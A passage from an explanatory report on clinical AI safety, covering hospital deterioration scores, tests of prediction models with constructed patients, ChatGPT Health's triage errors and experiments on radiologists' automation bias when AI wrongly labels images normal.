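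A missed patient counts as zero hours of warning, so the Rothman Index, which missed more than half, has a median warning time of zero. NEWS caught 2,271 more deteriorating patients than the Epic index, but it also raised alerts on 13,495 more patients, so part of its advantage came from alerting more often. At a lower threshold, where the two scores caught similar shares of deteriorating patients, the Epic index alerted on slightly more patients than NEWS.

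The researchers think eCART did best partly because it includes trends. Two of its most important inputs are the fastest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other five scores use. This might have helped the woman in HSIB's investigation, because eCART would still have included her low blood pressure from before the fluids raised it.

Two of the study's authors receive royalties from eCART, and one of them also owns part of the company behind it. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records, while the Epic and Rothman scores ran live, using only the data that had arrived by then. Two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, appeared to favour the Epic index over NEWS. The Vanderbilt researchers counted a call to the rapid response team as deterioration, which could have improved the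 Epic index's results if staff made those calls because they had seen its score.

### Whether alerts help patients

A score with modest accuracy may still save lives if staff respond well to its alerts. The most prominent evidence for this comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss each sepsis alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals that used it, and focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjustment for severity of illness, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points among patients whom the system also flagged as high risk, and adds that several of the study's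 authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS.

The study was large and took place in normal hospital use, but it did not randomly assign patients to quick or slow confirmation of the alert. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients with slow confirmations may have had smaller or overwhelmed care teams. As an invented example, suppose 11% of septic patients die on well-staffed wards and 19% on overstretched ones, however quickly anyone confirms the alert. If well-staffed wards confirm a larger share of their alerts quickly, patients with quick confirmations will die less often, even though the speed of confirmation makes no difference.

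| | Well-staffed wards | Overstretched wards | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within 3 hours | 44 deaths among 400 | 38 deaths among 200 | 82 among 600 (13.7%) |
| Not confirmed within 3 hours | 11 deaths among 100 | 57 deaths among 300 | 68 among 400 (17.0%) |

The gap is again 3.3 points, although in this example quick confirmation saves nobody. Only a large difference between wards would produce a gap of that size, so staffing alone may not explain the TREWS result. But other differences could add to it, such as how typical a patient's symptoms are. Clinicians are likely to confirm an alert quickly when the symptoms are typical, and patients with unusual symptoms may do worse because their illness is harder to identify and treat. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many such factors and describe the result as an association. A randomised trial avoids the problem, and researchers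 have since run one with a warning system based on nurses' documentation.

Epic's scores have also had favourable results. Dutta and colleagues cite a hospital where the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after it introduced alerts from the original model. That hospital identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts saved no lives.

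The newest study of the Deterioration Index covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals that began sending its alerts straight to their rapid response teams. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for the patients' risk. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, which could explain the improvement. But the hospitals also trained staff and changed how they worked, and the researchers credit the whole programme. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a review of earlier reviews, found only limited and inconsistent evidence that simple scores such as NEWS improve outcomes.

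The TREWS and New Jersey results concern patients whom the software flagged, so they can't show what happens to those it misses. Gallo and colleagues came closer to measuring this at Stanford by comparing patients on either side of the Epic index's alert threshold of 65. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second sets off an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. Patients just above the threshold appeared less likely to need intensive care or a rapid response call, or to have a cardiac arrest. If so, patients just below it did worse because they had no alert. In the Yale New Haven data, a threshold of 65 would have caught only 30% of the patients who deteriorated.

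## Tests with constructed patients

Hospital records can show how many deteriorating patients a model missed, but they include few patients in any one extreme state. Even in intensive care, hardly anyone takes six breaths a minute for two days, so a model can give such a patient a low risk score with little effect on its average accuracy. To find failures like this, researchers change values in a real record to create an artificial patient, then check whether the risk score responds.

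Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models with constructed patients on a large scale in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. Most of their tests were on models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data. The main dataset, MIMIC-III, has 21,139 records, and 13.2% of the patients died. Developers usually test a model on part of the same data, here 15%, which would contain about 420 deaths. If ten of the patients who died had dangerously slow breathing and the model missed them all, its sensitivity would fall by only 2.4 percentage points.

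### Building the patients

The researchers most fully tested a logistic regression and two versions of an LSTM, a neural network that reads a record hour by hour. One was a standard LSTM, and the other, a channel-wise LSTM, processes each vital sign separately before combining them. The researchers also tried a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and several models built from decision trees. They repeated some tests with models trained on eICU, a second public dataset with 30,681 records.

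Most of the tests started with five real patients who had survived with healthy vital signs. A program replaced one vital sign with abnormal values for all 48 hours and left everything else unchanged. In other tests it changed two or six signs at once, or the patient's ratings on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how well someone opens their eyes, speaks and moves. This produced 177,495 artificial patients.

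Another 12 came from a method called gradient ascent. The program works out which small changes to a survivor's record would increase the LSTM's prediction error fastest, makes those changes and repeats the process:

new record = old record + step size × gradient of the error

Because the original patient survived, a larger error means a higher predicted risk of death. Each step therefore moves the record closer to one for which the model would predict death. Nine of these patients had one vital sign that worsened over the 48 hours, and three had several. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 should get a high risk score.

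### How the scores responded

A healthy adult takes about 12 to 20 breaths a minute. If the program lowers a survivor's rate to a dangerous level, such as six, a model should predict a risk of death above the alert threshold of 0.22. None of the three main models raised an alert for critically slow breathing. When the program made the breathing dangerously fast instead, the LSTM's predicted risk rose markedly, but the channel-wise LSTM's averaged only 0.05.

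The researchers also mapped how strongly each of 16 artificial neurons in the LSTM responded as a vital sign changed. The neurons reacted sharply when breathing reached about 40 breaths a minute, but hardly at all when it was critically slow. Most also barely responded to blood sugar. The network had apparently not learned that these values mattered, so lowering the alert threshold slightly would not have fixed the problem.

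For logistic regression, part of the cause is that each input has a single fixed weight. If high blood sugar raises the predicted risk, low blood sugar must reduce it, even though both are dangerous. Developers can avoid this by giving low and high values separate weights, much as NEWS gives points for both slow and fast breathing. It is unclear whether the Epic Deterioration Index, also a logistic regression, has this weakness.

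The abstract says the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the constructed cases. Results varied widely by model and by type of test:

| Cases that raised an alert | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several abnormal vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual deterioration | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

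The LSTM had an advantage in the last row, because the program had used that model's own error to build the cases.

Some sicker patients got lower risk scores. When the program raised six vital signs to dangerous levels together, the logistic regression predicted a lower risk of death in every case than it had for the original healthy patient. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.58 for a patient with a weak movement response, but 0.01 for an otherwise identical patient who didn't move at all.

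Transformers responded better overall but also missed critically slow breathing and very high temperatures. Pias and colleagues also tried giving more weight in training to the patients who died, or adding artificial examples based on them. Neither helped much, probably because the new examples resembled patients already in the data and so did not cover the kinds that were missing.

### Predicting cancer survival

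The researchers ran similar tests on models that predict whether a cancer patient will survive for five years. When only tumour size was changed, the breast cancer model raised no alert at any size. It also raised none for the 816 cases with cancer in a small or moderate number of lymph nodes, though it flagged 74.4% of those with extensive spread. When tumour size, lymph nodes and grade (how abnormal the cells look) were all at their worst, it flagged at least 90% of cases. A lung cancer model did better, raising alerts in 80.1% of the tumour-size tests and 92.9% of the lymph-node tests. In its dataset, 84% of patients had died, so it had far more examples of poor outcomes to learn from.

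The breast cancer results are less alarming than they look. The researchers labelled cases of grade 2 or higher as having low survival, and counted it as a failure when the model raised no alert. But 81% of the real grade 3 patients in the dataset survived for five years, as did 79% of those with grade 4, so predicting survival was reasonable for many of the artificial patients. The artificial patients' tumours also measured up to 986 mm. The number of cases in each size group suggests an even spread, which would mean that about four in five had a breast tumour more than 20 cm across.

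### How far to trust the results

This study tested research models trained on public data, not products that hospitals buy. Deployed scores also miss many patients, but the study can't show whether they fail on the same vital signs.

Some of the artificial patients could hardly exist. One could talk normally but could not open their eyes or move, even in response to pain. Changing one vital sign alone is also unrealistic, because a serious illness usually affects several. Pias and colleagues used a statistic called the Wasserstein distance to measure how far their cases with several abnormal signs differed from the training data. It was 33.4, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test data. They call the poor performance "somewhat expected", but argue that it is unacceptable because real patients could have such vital signs.

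The correct score for a constructed patient is also debatable. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 mortality cases, and the researchers labelled the rest from published ranges for healthy vital signs. Under their labels, the model should predict death for any patient whose vital signs stayed in a critical range. Yet doctors can often correct low blood sugar quickly, so a real patient with it may well survive. A low predicted risk of death may then be accurate but misleading, as it was for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

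The scores that moved in the wrong direction are harder to defend. A patient's risk score shouldn't fall when six vital signs become dangerous, even if doctors may disagree about whether it should be 0.3 or 0.6.

Pias and colleagues want developers to build medical knowledge into these systems instead of relying on patient data alone. Developers could apply simple rules first, so that an obviously dangerous vital sign triggers an alert whatever the model predicts. The researchers acknowledge that writing such rules for changing vital signs takes a lot of work. Software could also flag patients unlike those in the training data and send them to a doctor, but if it were too strict it would refer too many. The researchers also suggest using a language model as the first filter, after careful testing.

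### ChatGPT Health's advice in emergencies

Researchers have also used constructed patients to test chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give the public guidance on health, including how soon to see a doctor. No physician checked its advice before a patient acted on it.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 30 invented medical scenarios a few days after its launch. Each scenario had one version with measurements such as blood tests and another with only symptoms and medical history. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to decide how urgent each case was. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the scenario included a comment that might sway the judgement of urgency, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. That made 16 variants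 of each version and 960 answers in all. For each one, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

When the doctors had judged that only the emergency department was appropriate, ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent in 33 of 64 answers (52%). These answers covered only two illnesses. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, for the other five. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and the tool got all 128 of the new answers right. The error rate across all six illnesses was 17%. Because the researchers chose which illnesses to include, neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how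 often the tool would miss a real emergency.

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of an inhaler had only partly helped. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was slightly raised, a warning that the lungs were struggling. ChatGPT Health identified the raised carbon dioxide but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

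An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that the tool is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. In the study, the tool was told to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region. They used one variant of each case and varied its wording and how the model had to answer. The table shows the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies.

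| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter only | 21% |

With the original prompt, all the errors were about the asthma patient without measurements. A doctor who audited the retest did not agree that this patient needed to go to the emergency department. All six models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department every time, but ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16 answers. Those 13 answers are better evidence of a real weakness in ChatGPT Health than the overall figure of 52%.

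Whether a free-text answer counts as an error also depends heavily on the scoring. Many of the answers counted as errors told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Two language models scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A patient who followed it might reach hospital in time, but only if they had a glucose meter and understood the instruction.

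Companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Physicians who compared its answers with other physicians' answers found that the model missed warning signs or a need for referral less often. The announcement does not give results for the cases that ChatGPT Health got wrong.

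### From a low score to a harmed patient

A constructed patient can reveal that a model misses a dangerous state, but how many people this would harm also depends on what happens in the hospital:

patients harmed = patients in that state × share the model misses × share of those that staff also miss × share of those harmed by the delay

The intensive care tests estimate only the second term. The third term may be fairly small for extreme vital signs. A very slow breathing rate is in the record because a nurse counted it or a monitor measured it, so someone has had a chance to notice it. Unlike a faint tumour on an X-ray, six breaths a minute would worry a nurse even if the model's score stayed low. This protection is weaker if staff check on the patient less often because of a low score.

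Researchers seldom test the same models on both constructed and real patients. Bontrup (2026) did so in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, using models that choose between levels of urgency. The best ones got 72.1% of 233 constructed cases right and agreed with an existing algorithm on 56.1% of 10,000 real ones. The existing algorithm may have been wrong in some cases, so the gap doesn't show that real patients are harder to triage.

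Another approach is to alter real records and use what later happened to the patient as the right answer, so that nobody has to judge what score the patient deserved. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes a study that paired emergency patients who looked equally sick on arrival, where one patient in each pair later got worse and the other did not. Several language models picked out the patient who got worse at rates well above chance. When the researchers added that this patient was a frequent visitor to the emergency department, the models switched to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. No emergency staff took part, so the study could not measure how often a nurse or doctor would have overruled the model.

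## Reader experiments on the effect of a wrong "normal"

LungIMPACT could not show whether the reporters would have found more of the AI's missed tumours on their own. An experiment can, by having radiologists read the same images with and without the AI's output. The tumours are equally hard to see both times, so their difficulty cancels out:

effect of a wrong "normal" = share of tumours missed with the AI − share of the same tumours missed without it

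If radiologists miss 40% of the tumours both with and without the AI, the tumours are simply hard to see. If they miss 40% without the AI and 60% with it, the AI accounts for the extra 20 percentage points.

Subtracting the results of one reading from those of the other shows the AI's effect only if nothing else changes between the two. Radiologists may remember an image, get used to the test or become more cautious. For this reason, researchers usually leave several weeks between readings, and careful studies also have half the radiologists start with the AI and half without it.

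### Ten readers and 14 missed breast cancers

Most of these experiments use mammograms, including the most recent one. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) gave 60 cases to 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later they read the cases again with AI from Lunit, which marked any area it scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

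On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (10 cancers) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

Readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it on the healthy cases with false marks, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This is surprising because readers who simply followed the AI would have raised more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of the cases, a healthy woman whose images had three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, and two did with it. A low score next to a mark may have reassured them, even though the researchers counted the mark as a false positive.

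On both kinds of AI error, the readers became less inclined to call a woman back for tests. The AI could have caused this, but every reader did the unaided round first, so they may have grown more cautious about recalling women for some other reason. Having half of them start with the AI would have shown whether it was the cause.

The experiment was also small, and the team called it a pilot, according to AuntMinnie. Two-thirds of the cases had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening, and the AI missed 35% of the cancers. Readers who noticed so many errors might have trusted the AI less than they would at work, which would make the real effect larger. But no patient depended on their answers, so they may have checked the AI's output less carefully than usual. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience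 of reading with AI.

### Less searching or a different judgement

Cameras tracked the readers' eyes during both rounds. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers made 0.47 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second without the AI and 0.44 with it. Hall quotes the researchers as concluding that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to the undetected tumours. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane goes further, writing in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism".

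The change in gaze looks too small for reduced search to explain the extra missed cancers. Readers paused about one time fewer out of 12 over a 25-second reading, while the share of cancers they missed rose from 29% to 61%. Reduced search could explain this only if most of the lost pauses would have landed on the tumour, and a rate for the whole image can't show that. Dismissing the tumour could also have caused the drop in pauses, since readers probably go back to something they find suspicious. Pesapane says readers also dwelled for less time on the cancer cases, but the researchers' abstract reports shorter fixations only on the healthy cases with false marks.

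*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes another way a wrong "normal" can mislead a reader. The reader sees the abnormality but isn't sure what it is, and takes the absence of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. The invented Dr A made this kind of mistake when she noticed the prominent hilum and attributed it to the aorta. Misjudging an abnormality that one has seen may be common even without AI. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of radiologists' missed cancers to never looking at the right area. In many of the other cases, the radiologist presumably did look there.

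The difference matters because telling radiologists to search the whole image won't help those who saw the tumour and dismissed it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether a reader's gaze landed on each tumour that the reader found without the AI but missed with it.

A Swedish experiment gives some support to the second explanation. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Two of the radiologists read each mammogram. With the AI, the first readers changed 66 results from positive to negative, including 25 for women who had cancer, and two from negative to positive. The second reader changed 102 results to negative, including 32 for women who had cancer.

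Nearly all these changes concerned findings that the radiologists had rated 3 on a scale from 1 (no lesion) to 5 (definitely malignant). When they had rated a finding 4 or 5, they almost always stood by it. This suggests that the AI swayed radiologists mainly when they were already unsure, although an obvious lesion is also harder to overlook on a second reading.

After discussing the doubtful cases, the radiologists missed 39 cancers with the AI that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the radiologists had moved towards its balance of more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. The same shift would explain why the British readers missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Both experiments used Lunit's software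 and always put the unaided reading first.

### Older software and invented results

Two decades ago, Alberdi and colleagues found a similar effect with an earlier program, R2 ImageChecker, which printed marks on a copy of the mammogram. They gave 60 cases, half of them with cancer, to 20 readers who had the program's marks. These readers found so few of the cancers that the researchers recruited 19 others to read the same cases without the marks. The table shows how often each group correctly recalled the woman.

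| What the program did with the cancer | Cancers | Readers without the program | Readers with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 46% | 21% |

The gap was largest for cancers where the program had marked nothing. Six senior readers later helped identify six cancers that were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six cancers, the figures in the last row are 54% and 33%.

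The two groups read the same cases but were made up of different people, who may have differed in skill. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they recruited the second group only after seeing the first group's results. In the first row, readers with the program did nine points worse even on cancers that it had marked correctly, where it should have helped them. That gap could be chance, but if it reflects a weaker group of readers, the effect of a missing mark may be closer to 16 points than 25.

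The readers with the program also seem not to have noticed how many more cancers it was missing. They had all used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about three cancers in ten, but this time the researchers had chosen cases so that it missed two in three. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share as before. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook a change in current AI's performance after a software update.

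The earlier trial had a better design, since all 50 readers saw 180 cases both with and without the program, in random order. It found no average effect on sensitivity. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and found that the program raised sensitivity by 1.6 points for 44 of the readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most accurate readers on the 15 hardest. The program may have hurt the best readers most because they were the ones who could find the hard tumours unaided. However, the researchers chose where to divide the readers and the cases after looking at the data, so another experiment would have to confirm the result.

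Researchers can also invent the AI's output, which lets them choose which tumours it misses. A team in Rhode Island did this with chest X-rays between 2020 and 2022. They told six radiologists that the results came from real programs with an AUC above 0.85. The radiologists read 90 X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They did this four times, at least a month apart. The invented results wrongly labelled four of the cancers "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal". One radiologist realised the results were invented, so the analysis covered the other five.

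| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | False alarms when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on the patient's file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The first column covers only 20 readings per session (five radiologists and four tumours), so 33% is about seven misses. The increase is still striking, because the radiologists had missed almost none of these tumours without the AI. They could detect the tumours, but a wrong "normal" from the AI sometimes changed their decision.

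Radiologists were more willing to disagree with the AI's false alarms if no record of the disagreement would remain. They also missed fewer cancers when the AI's result was not kept on file (26.7%, against 33.0% when it was), but that difference could be due to chance.

Radiologists missed fewer tumours in the session with boxes, even though a tumour that the AI called normal never had a box. The researchers suggest that the boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the images without one. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times, so practice may also have helped.

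A larger experiment with invented AI output compared radiologists with different levels of experience. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes how Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The supposed AI was right on the first ten, which built trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct answers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% in the middle group, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

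These falls measure the AI's influence less cleanly than a paired reading would, because they compare answers on different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. A wrong category is also not necessarily a missed cancer, since it can be too high.

Experience gave even better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. This result concerns false alarms, however, where a radiologist can examine the marked spot and recognise a normal artery. When the AI misses an abnormality, there is no mark to show them where to look. The British mammography readers were also experienced,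 yet they missed far more cancers with the AI than without it.

### How radiologists can trust AI too little and too much

Other experiments have found that radiologists give AI less weight than it deserves. For the largest of them, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues hired 180 radiologists through companies that report X-rays for US hospitals. The radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, with or without the AI's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did.

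The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough, an error called automation neglect. They also treated the AI's estimates as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image. Seeing the AI's estimates made the radiologists more accurate when its predictions were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain.

A simple model shows how radiologists can underrate AI in general and still follow it into a miss. Odds are the probability that the patient has a tumour divided by the probability that they don't. A rational reader would update them as follows:

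log odds after seeing the AI = log odds before + *w* × log likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the AI gives this result for patients with a tumour and for patients without one. The weight *w* should be 1. A lower weight is automation neglect, and a higher one is automation bias.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow behind a rib, thinks there is a 40% chance that it is a tumour, and orders a CT scan whenever the chance is above 20%. The AI then labels the image "normal". Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%, so the likelihood ratio for a "normal" result is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or one-eighth. But its sensitivity is only 50% on shadows this faint, so the correct ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or five-eighths.

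| How the radiologist uses the "normal" | Chance of a tumour |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% |
| Gives full weight to the AI's average accuracy | 8% |
| Gives half weight to the AI's average accuracy | 19% |
| Gives full weight to its accuracy on faint shadows | 29% |

The radiologist in the third row discounts the AI's advice by half and still decides against the scan. The correct decision, shown in the last row, is to order it. The mistake comes from applying the AI's overall accuracy to a case that is hard for both the AI and the radiologist. The numbers are invented, but Agarwal and colleagues found this combination of errors in their data. They also proved that automation neglect alone could never make the AI's advice harmful, but that ignoring the correlation could.

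Radiologists may also treat marks and missing marks differently. Most AI marks are false alarms, so people who work with the software learn to doubt them. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, participants took the program's false alarm rate into account when it classified a mammogram as positive, but not when it classified one as negative. Alberdi and colleagues point out that relying on a missing mark can be sensible, because if a program marks most healthy images, an image without marks is more likely to be healthy. A radiologist can therefore show both automation neglect towards the AI's marks and automation bias towards their absence.

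On balance, these effects often favour the AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 and their sensitivity from 81.7% to 87.2%, although chance could explain the increase in sensitivity. They looked at the tumour for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4), and their gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%). Reading took about as long as it did without AI.

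Looking longer at marked areas and less elsewhere helps when the AI has marked the tumour and would be expected to hurt when the tumour is somewhere else. The averages combine both situations. Suppose the AI finds nine tumours in ten, and radiologists' sensitivity falls by 32 points on the tenth, as it did in the British experiment. A gain of 3.6 points on the other nine would offset this. An experiment can therefore show that AI improves cancer detection overall even if radiologists catch far fewer of the tumours it misses.

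### What happens when tumours are rare

In most of these experiments, at least a third of the patients had cancer. Tumours are much rarer in practice, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening test in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something.

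*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal screening queue, under fictitious names. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the 14 participating radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the radiologists reading the normal queue had missed 30% of them. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the queue were found by all six readers.

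The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, radiologists had no day's work to get through, and a false alarm did not lead to unnecessary tests for a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real. The Swedish experiment found a similar gap. The radiologists who originally screened the women caught 61% of the cancers. The study's radiologists, working without AI on a set in which half the women had cancer, caught 81%, but they also raised false alarms for 33% of healthy women, compared with 2% in the original screening.

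Sorting by AI makes tumours even rarer among the images marked normal. In the earlier example of 10,000 chest X-rays, 0.6% of all images showed cancer, but only 0.075% of the "normal" ones did. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists who read a low-risk list to miss a larger share of tumours and raise fewer false alarms. If so, the doctor's check would be weakest on the images marked normal, where it is the only protection against the AI's misses.

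The evidence so far doesn't show how large this effect would be. The studies compare a prevalence of about 1% with one of 50%, and the effect may not keep growing below 1%. Evans and colleagues thought that a change from 0.3% to 1% was too small to matter. But a radiologist working through an ordinary list of chest X-rays also sees many infections, enlarged hearts and old scars, and so gets regular practice at finding something. A list of AI "normals" contains few abnormalities of any kind. In Storey and colleagues' trial, about one in 400 was a known significant miss.

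Radiologists are also being partly rational when they require stronger evidence before reporting a finding. A faint shadow on an image from a low-risk list is more likely to be harmless than the same shadow on an unsorted X-ray. A careful radiologist who takes this into account will leave some real tumours unreported.

Telling readers that an image is "normal" may lead them to miss more cancers than showing no message would. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 volunteers without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, one in ten of which showed a cancer. Some groups saw a message only when the software suspected cancer. Others saw a message on every image, such as "Cancer Absent". The volunteers missed more cancers when every image carried a message, and they depended more on the software being right. The miss rate was lowest when suspicious images were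 marked "Cancer Present" and the rest were left blank. Nobody has shown that radiologists would respond the same way, but the result is a reason to doubt that an explicit "No Findings" is safer than a blank.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the prevalence effect as hard to mitigate. Over-reliance on the software may be easier to change. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) reduced it by strongly warning volunteers about the software's errors.

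### Few experiments with falsely low risk scores

No published study appears to have given doctors or nurses a falsely low deterioration score and measured whether they still recognised that the patient was getting worse.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* is the closest experiment to a test of falsely low scores for deteriorating patients. Intensive care doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. Each doctor examined a mannequin and its data, with an experimenter playing the nurse, and then prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure for the next hour. An AI recommended treatment that was safe in some cases and unsafe in others. The experiment tests whether doctors resist bad advice about a patient they already know is seriously ill. A falsely low score does harm earlier, because it gives doctors no reason to go to the bedside.

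*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a second experiment, a randomised study using written cases, in which clinicians diagnosed patients less accurately after seeing the output of a deliberately biased model. Explanations of the model's output did not fully correct this. But these clinicians, too, were given a case and asked to diagnose it.

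Most of the evidence on how ward staff respond when a system raises no alert is illustrative. *Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, describes a hypothetical new nurse who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". The example is believable, and HSIB's investigation found that a falling paper score reassured real staff, but neither shows how often this happens.

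The X-ray experiments would need changes to work on a ward, where the main question is whether anyone goes to look at the patient. Researchers could give nurses a simulated ward with several patients and let one of them slowly deteriorate. Some nurses would see a low score for that patient, some a high score and some no score. Researchers could then compare how long each group took to call a doctor, to see whether the low score delayed the call. The group without a score would show how quickly nurses noticed the decline on their own.

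## Trials of different ways to divide the work

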